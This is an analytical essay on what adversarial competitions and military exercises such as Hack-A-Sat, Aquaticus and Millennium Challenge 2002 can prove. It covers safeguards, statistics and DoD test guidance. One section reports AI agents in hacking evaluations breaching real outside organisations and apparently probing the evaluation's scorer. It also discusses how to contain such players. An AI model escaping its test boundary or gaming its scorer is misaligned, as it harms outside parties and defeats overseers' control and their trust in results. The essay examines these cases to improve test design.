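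More than 700 teams entered the online qualifying round of Hack-A-Sat, a US contest in hacking satellites, in April 2023. Five teams were selected for the final, which took place on 11 and 12 August at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force's first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023) reports that seven of the nine challenges involved hacking into Moonlighter, a satellite in orbit. The Italian team mHACKeroni won the first prize of $50,000, and Poland Can Into Space won $30,000 for second place.

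Earlier editions used satellite simulators on the ground. Using a real satellite made the contest more realistic but limited the number of players. Moonlighter passed within reach a limited number of times during the event, so the organisers settled on five finalists to keep the game fair and interesting. A simulator is available all day and can run in many copies, so it remains the better choice for sorting 700 teams.

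The final showed that contestants could work on an operational satellite under competition conditions. The ranking compares the five teams, but it is a poor guide to the security of other satellites because the organisers built Moonlighter as a target and chose the challenges. A successful break-in showed that a team could solve a problem the organisers had made solvable. Estimating how well a normal satellite resists attack would require testing one that its makers had tried to protect, and counting the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

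Moonlighter's design also made it a safe target. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes it as about the size of a toaster, with no propulsion, so even a contestant with complete control of its software couldn't steer it into another satellite. The organisers could therefore allow serious attacks without relying on the contestants' good behaviour to prevent a deliberate collision.

### Players that leave the arena

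In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that AI agents had reached real outside systems while being tested on their hacking skills. OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. METR, a research organisation that investigated the OpenAI case, concluded that August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

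These agents were in exercises that allowed hacking, and the designers had relied on a boundary to keep the hacking harmless. A player that is good at getting past barriers can treat the boundary as another one to get past, so the exercise tests the boundary from the start, even if the organisers didn't plan to. When an exercise is meant to measure dangerous skills, the boundary is under the most strain if the player turns out to be highly skilled. A written rule against leaving helps only if the player understands and obeys it, and whether an AI agent will do so may be one of the things the organisers are testing.

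In the simpler setting of Aquaticus, Beason and colleagues made the two safety behaviours compulsory because they expected errors in the entries and unforeseen interactions. *OpRegion* returns stray boats to the field and keeps them within range of the remote controls that people use to take over in an emergency. *AvoidCollision* stops boats, and the organisers set it as a last resort for when an entry's own steering had already failed.

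When the weather pushed several boats over the boundary in October 2023, a person on shore was ready to take control of them. The designers had planned for the boundary to fail sometimes, which is safer than assuming it never will.

Stopping works well as a safe response for boats because a stopped boat floats. A fixed-wing drone falls if it stops, so its organisers need a different response, such as circling or landing in an empty area. Each type of player needs its own safe response. For a software agent, it could be to cut all its connections and save the record for investigators.

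The space needed around an arena depends on how fast a player moves and how fast someone can react. If a person takes 20 seconds to notice that a vehicle has left and take control of it, a boat moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time, and a drone moving at 18 metres per second travels 360. A software agent may be able to contact an outside computer in the same 20 seconds, and a computer network has no surrounding space to give a person time to stop it. Organisers of software tests therefore can't rely on someone stepping in, and have to block every outside connection by default and open only those the test needs.

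The compulsory behaviours also had weaknesses. They ran on the boats, in the same control software as the entries they were supposed to restrain, and the configuration faults in some learned entries affected how well collision avoidance worked. A safeguard outside the tested system is harder to disturb. The people with remote controls were one such safeguard, and Moonlighter's lack of an engine was another, since no software change could give it one. One entry also planned to exploit OpRegion by forcing opponents out and profiting from their slow return. Organisers should therefore test their safeguards in play, against opponents who are free to exploit them.

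Organisers can also test the boundary before the scored games begin. They ask one team to leave the arena and reach a harmless marker just outside it. Reaching the marker earns a score, and people can practise responding to an escape while little is at stake. Even if nobody escapes in 100 attempts, the true chance of escape could still be as high as about 3 percent per attempt, which would produce around 30 escapes in a thousand later games. This figure applies only to players like those in the trial, so organisers need to repeat the test when a more capable player arrives.

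Strict limits on methods would make escapes rarer, but they would also have stopped the marines from using their cardboard box. Organisers can instead limit the effects of a move and let participants choose the method. SABER's red team may use any route into a vehicle but has to confine its effects to the AI. Hack-A-Sat's finalists could attack a working satellite because it had no engine. This approach costs more because somebody has to build the cage, clear the airspace or launch the satellite. Some tests still need to forbid particular methods because no affordable arena could contain the damage. Their organisers should publish the forbidden methods with the score, so that readers know which attacks the system did not face.

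## How much a game result can prove

Suppose a navy wants a program to steer the boats that guard a harbour, and one candidate has won most of its games of Aquaticus. To conclude from those wins that the program will stop real intruders, the navy has to rely on five premises:

1. The game demands what the task demands.
2. The opponent was as capable, and as free to act, as a real intruder.
3. The score tracks what matters in the harbour.
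4. There were enough games to rule out luck.
5. The conditions of the game carry over to the harbour.

The argument depends on all five premises. If the navy is 90 percent sure of each, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 59 percent (0.9⁵) sure that all five are true. If one is false, the program may still work in the harbour, but the wins are poor evidence that it will.

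### Does the game resemble the task?

Capture the flag and harbour defence both require boats to intercept an intruder without leaving a gap for the next one. But a tagged boat in Aquaticus turns around and drives home, which a smuggler would not do. The players also know which boats are opponents, while harbour defenders have to pick out an intruder among ferries and fishing boats. A program could win every game without being able to recognise an intruder or stop one that refuses to turn back.

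The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists what can vary in a real mission, including weather, terrain, bystanders, teammates and the enemy's actions. It estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Any game covers only a tiny share of these combinations.

No other affordable test would cover them all either, so the guidebook recommends breaking a mission into parts and working out what the system must do, where, when and with whom. Capture the flag could then test how well a program divides its boats among several intruders, and a separate test could cover how well it recognizes them. But parts that work separately may fail together. For example, a program that divides its boats well when it knows who the intruders are may do badly when it has to guess.

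A loss in a game is better evidence of how a program will perform outside it than a win is. A program that can't cover two attackers on an empty rectangle of water is very unlikely to do so among ferries, unless it lost for a reason specific to the game, such as the faulty configuration files of October 2023.

### An opponent who wasn't allowed to win

The best-known dispute about how freely an opponent may act concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military event. It ran in July and August 2002 and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. It involved more than 13,500 troops at 25 locations and combined live forces with simulated ones. Its main purpose was to assess Rapid Decisive Operations, a new concept for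 fast campaigns, in a scenario set in 2007.

In Millennium Challenge 2002, Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded Red, the forces of a rogue general on the Gulf, against the American side, Blue. He gives his own account in the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Because Blue could intercept electronic messages, Red sent its most sensitive ones by courier and directed aircraft with flashing lights from control towers instead of radio. On 26 July Red rehearsed an attack with about two thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue didn't react. Blue had given Red an ultimatum that expired the next day, so Red struck first, with aircraft, ships and missiles. Some of the attacks came from commercial ships, and Red defeated Blue's simulated battle group within ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive.

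A retired naval officer with 30 years of experience in surface warfare assessed the damage. His list of losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The exercise's controllers ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that they based this number on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. A later check showed that a fault in the simulation had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer removed every hit by those missiles, only the cruiser *Antietam* came off his list.

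The controllers also restricted what Red could do:

- They didn't let Red lay mines or fire on Blue's ships from merchant vessels before the exercise began.
- For twelve hours each night, Red could not start a major attack. Under the rules of 29 July, Blue's land forces could start fights at night but Red's could not.
- From the same day, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper.
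- Red's air-defence units had to turn on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, to clear the way for a landing.
- The director refused Van Riper permission to use nerve agent against an invasion.
- On 5 August, when Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them.

Van Riper concluded that from 29 July Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy, and he found it hard to see how scripted events could be used to assess the concept. He rated the effect of each restriction separately and thought, for example, that the slanted news coverage in the scenario made little difference.

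General W. F. Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered Van Riper at a press conference that September, transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan said Van Riper was judging an experiment as if it were an exercise. In a war, Blue would have waited for a contaminated landing area to clear, but it couldn't do so here because the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours.

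Kernan also had an explanation for the lost fleet. The live ships had to use training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved Blue's simulated ships there too, although the Navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. Technicians had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because the defences were attacking civilian traffic.

The organisers wanted results that didn't depend on who won. AFCEA's *Facing the Challenges of The New Millennium* lists among their goals recommendations for current doctrine and training, and objectives for later experiments. They also tested a flying command post, which Blue's commander used to stay in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, losing contact for only about 15 minutes.

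This defence works for the command post, because testing it required aircraft and radios more than a free opponent, but not for Rapid Decisive Operations, because whether a campaign is rapid or decisive depends on what the enemy does to slow it down. Kernan insisted that the organisers "did not preconceive anything". That is hard to reconcile with a scripted surrender, though keeping a landing on schedule is different from deciding in advance that the concept would pass. Joint Forces Command put forward only two of its four main ideas and held the others back for more work.

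Red's victory also proves less than its fame suggests, because a fleet close to shore with some of its defences off is not a fair model of the US Navy. Kernan pointed out that a simulation can be stopped, reset and run again. Repeating the attack with the ships over the horizon and their defences working would have shown how much the artificial conditions helped Red, but he didn't mention any such rerun.

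Every exercise has to restrict its opponent in some way, if only for safety. Organisers can keep the results useful by recording each move they forbid and what the opponent hoped to gain from it, much as Van Riper did. Readers can then discount the results that a forbidden move might have changed.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose one program wins every game by five captures to four, while another draws every game 0–0. The first is better at capture the flag, but a harbourmaster should prefer the second, because the first lets four intruders through in every game. The research institute CNAS (2025) warns more generally that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

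Scoring a program only by how many intruders get through would help, but it would also favour a program that blocks every ferry. A single score can nearly always be improved at the expense of something it doesn't measure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires several measures for AI-enabled systems, including how often a system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how well its user can predict its behaviour.

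Organisers can get much of the same benefit by publishing the full record of every game, including positions, tags and captures. The navy could then calculate its own score for harbour defence, which it couldn't do with a jury's ranking like the one from Berlin.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose the candidate really wins 65 percent of its games against a certain opponent, and testers want to tell this from an even match. They usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists (5 percent *significance*) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent *power*). The number of games they need is about

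((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5))² ≈ 85

The factors 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two chosen risks, and the square roots measure how much luck affects a single game. At ten minutes each, 85 games take about 14 hours, without counting the time to recharge boats or wait for better weather. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| True win rate | Games needed | Playing time |
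|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 3 hours |
| 65% | 85 | 14 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 32 hours |
| 55% | 783 | 130 hours |

These figures leave out ties, which would increase the number of games needed. They also assume that the games are independent. If all 85 take place in one afternoon's wind against one opponent, the result is precise but applies only to that wind and that opponent. The Department of Defense guidebook makes the same point about repeated tests, which show how much results vary under one set of conditions but not how the system performs under others.

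Rare accidents need far more games. If an accident has probability *p* in each game, the chance of seeing none in 22 games is

(1 − *p*)²²

which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.13. A competition as long as the one in October 2023 could therefore pass without a serious accident and still leave room, at 95 percent confidence, for a rate of about 13 percent per game. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 games without an accident, or about 50 hours of play. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes nearly 3,000 games and 500 hours.

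A simulator can play 3,000 games overnight, but those games measure the accident rate in the simulator, which leaves out the accidents its programmers didn't think of. The guidebook therefore treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. It recommends simulating many conditions, then repeating some of the tests live to see if the results agree.

Testers can also choose their games better. The guidebook recommends *design of experiments*, which varies several conditions at once according to a plan, and *sequential testing*, which uses earlier results to decide what to test next. If the boats do well in calm water and badly in a crosscurrent, the next day's games should mostly be in a crosscurrent. But testers need to set the stopping rule before they start. If they stop as soon as their favourite is far enough ahead, the risk of a false result is much higher than 5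 percent.

### When conditions change

Even 3,000 games under realistic conditions would show only how a system performs under those conditions. Crowley and colleagues' policy won 99 of 100 simulated games, which was good evidence of how it performed in the simulator, but it won only one of three games on the river.

A test in the right place can also go out of date. The guidebook gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for a minor conflict. Commanders may later need it in a major war, where the enemy blocks GPS. Soldiers have often used equipment for purposes its designers never intended, so testers can't assume the mission will stay the same.

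The system itself may also change. The guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle that keeps learning in service. After getting stuck on fallen branches, it learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might keep it off good dirt roads. A test result describes such a vehicle only at the time of the test, unless the vehicle's makers freeze its software.

No test before deployment can remove this uncertainty, so the guidebook recommends testing the system after it enters service too, with continuous monitoring and red teams that try to make it fail. It also recommends *runtime assurance*, in which a separate safeguard monitors the system and intervenes when it leaves the conditions or limits that testers have approved. In the harbour, the safeguard could hand control to a person when the current is stronger than any in the trials. This helps only with conditions that the safeguard can detect, such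 as a strong current, and it might miss an intruder using a new trick.

### Who enters and what gets published

A competition ranks only the programs that enter. One contest in cooperative decision-making, held with the 2026 AAMAS conference, set problems in firefighting, cybersecurity and ride-sharing. Eight teams registered, but only one submitted an entry, for the ride-sharing problem, so it won unopposed. That win is no evidence about the state of the art, though comparing the entry with the organisers' baseline programs can still show whether it improves on simple methods.

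A large field causes a different problem, since the best record in it is likely to be partly luck. Suppose 20 programs each play ten games against the same outside opponent, and each has an even chance in every game. A given program wins eight or more games only about 5 percent of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

or about two in three. Someone who reads only about the winner sees an 80 percent win rate from a program that is no better than its opponent. Organisers can correct for this by having the winner play a new set of games and reporting only those as its win rate.

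Published results are also selective, because companies have little reason to publicise a failed demonstration and armed forces have good reasons to hide a weakness from an enemy. Results that are released can be delayed for years. Kernan told reporters in 2002 that much of Van Riper's report would probably be releasable. A researcher at the National Security Archive requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, after five agencies had reviewed it. Until then, the public could read the organisers' explanation but not the detailed report it was meant to answer.

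Secrecy may be justified, but it affects how much outsiders should believe the results. A reader who sees ten successful trials can't estimate a success rate without knowing whether ten or a hundred were run. Organisers could publish the number of registrations, entries and abandoned games without revealing how anyone's system works.

### What US guidance asks for

The Department of Defense manual took effect in December 2024 and sets rules for *operational testing*, which examines whether a system works in realistic use. Testers must evaluate the AI together with the rest of the system and its users, and document unexpected behaviour. Survivability tests must include attempts to deceive the AI and corrupt its data.

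The manual also requires test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. The equivalent in a game would be an opponent the entrants haven't faced. Most of the competitions described so far partly meet this standard, because entrants don't know exactly what their rivals will do, but a public default opponent doesn't meet it at all.

As issued, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. An extension was planned for when testing procedures for these had matured. The gap is significant here because many of the boats and drones in these games learned their policies by reinforcement learning.

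The September 2025 guidebook is broader but only advisory. It recommends adversarial testing to find weaknesses and check defences, and warns that testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong. It also asks testers to combine evidence from simulations, live tests and mathematical proofs into an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is fit for its purpose. A game result would be one piece of evidence in that case, and the rest of the evidence would have to support the five premises.

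### Finding faults and estimating odds

Wargamers such as Peter Perla have long valued games more for exploring decisions and raising questions than for calculating the odds of an outcome. The same is largely true of games between machines. One clear failure shows that failure is possible, and it doesn't take many games to find a common one. A fault that appears in 10 percent of games has about a 90 percent chance of appearing at least once in 22 games, while a fault that appears in 1 percent of games has only about a 20 percent chance.

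A good opponent looks for faults, which makes a game more likely to reveal them. Suppose a boat leaves its flag unguarded in one ordinary game out of 100, but an opponent that suspects this weakness can trigger it in half of its games. Five games against that opponent have about a 97 percent chance of revealing the fault.

The opponent's skill makes the result a poor estimate of how often the boat will fail in service. The boat fails in 1 percent of games against ordinary opponents and 50 percent against the one that knows the weakness, so its failure rate in a real harbour depends on how many intruders know about it. The navy can't learn that number from more games, but it can fix the fault and then invite the opponent back to look for another.
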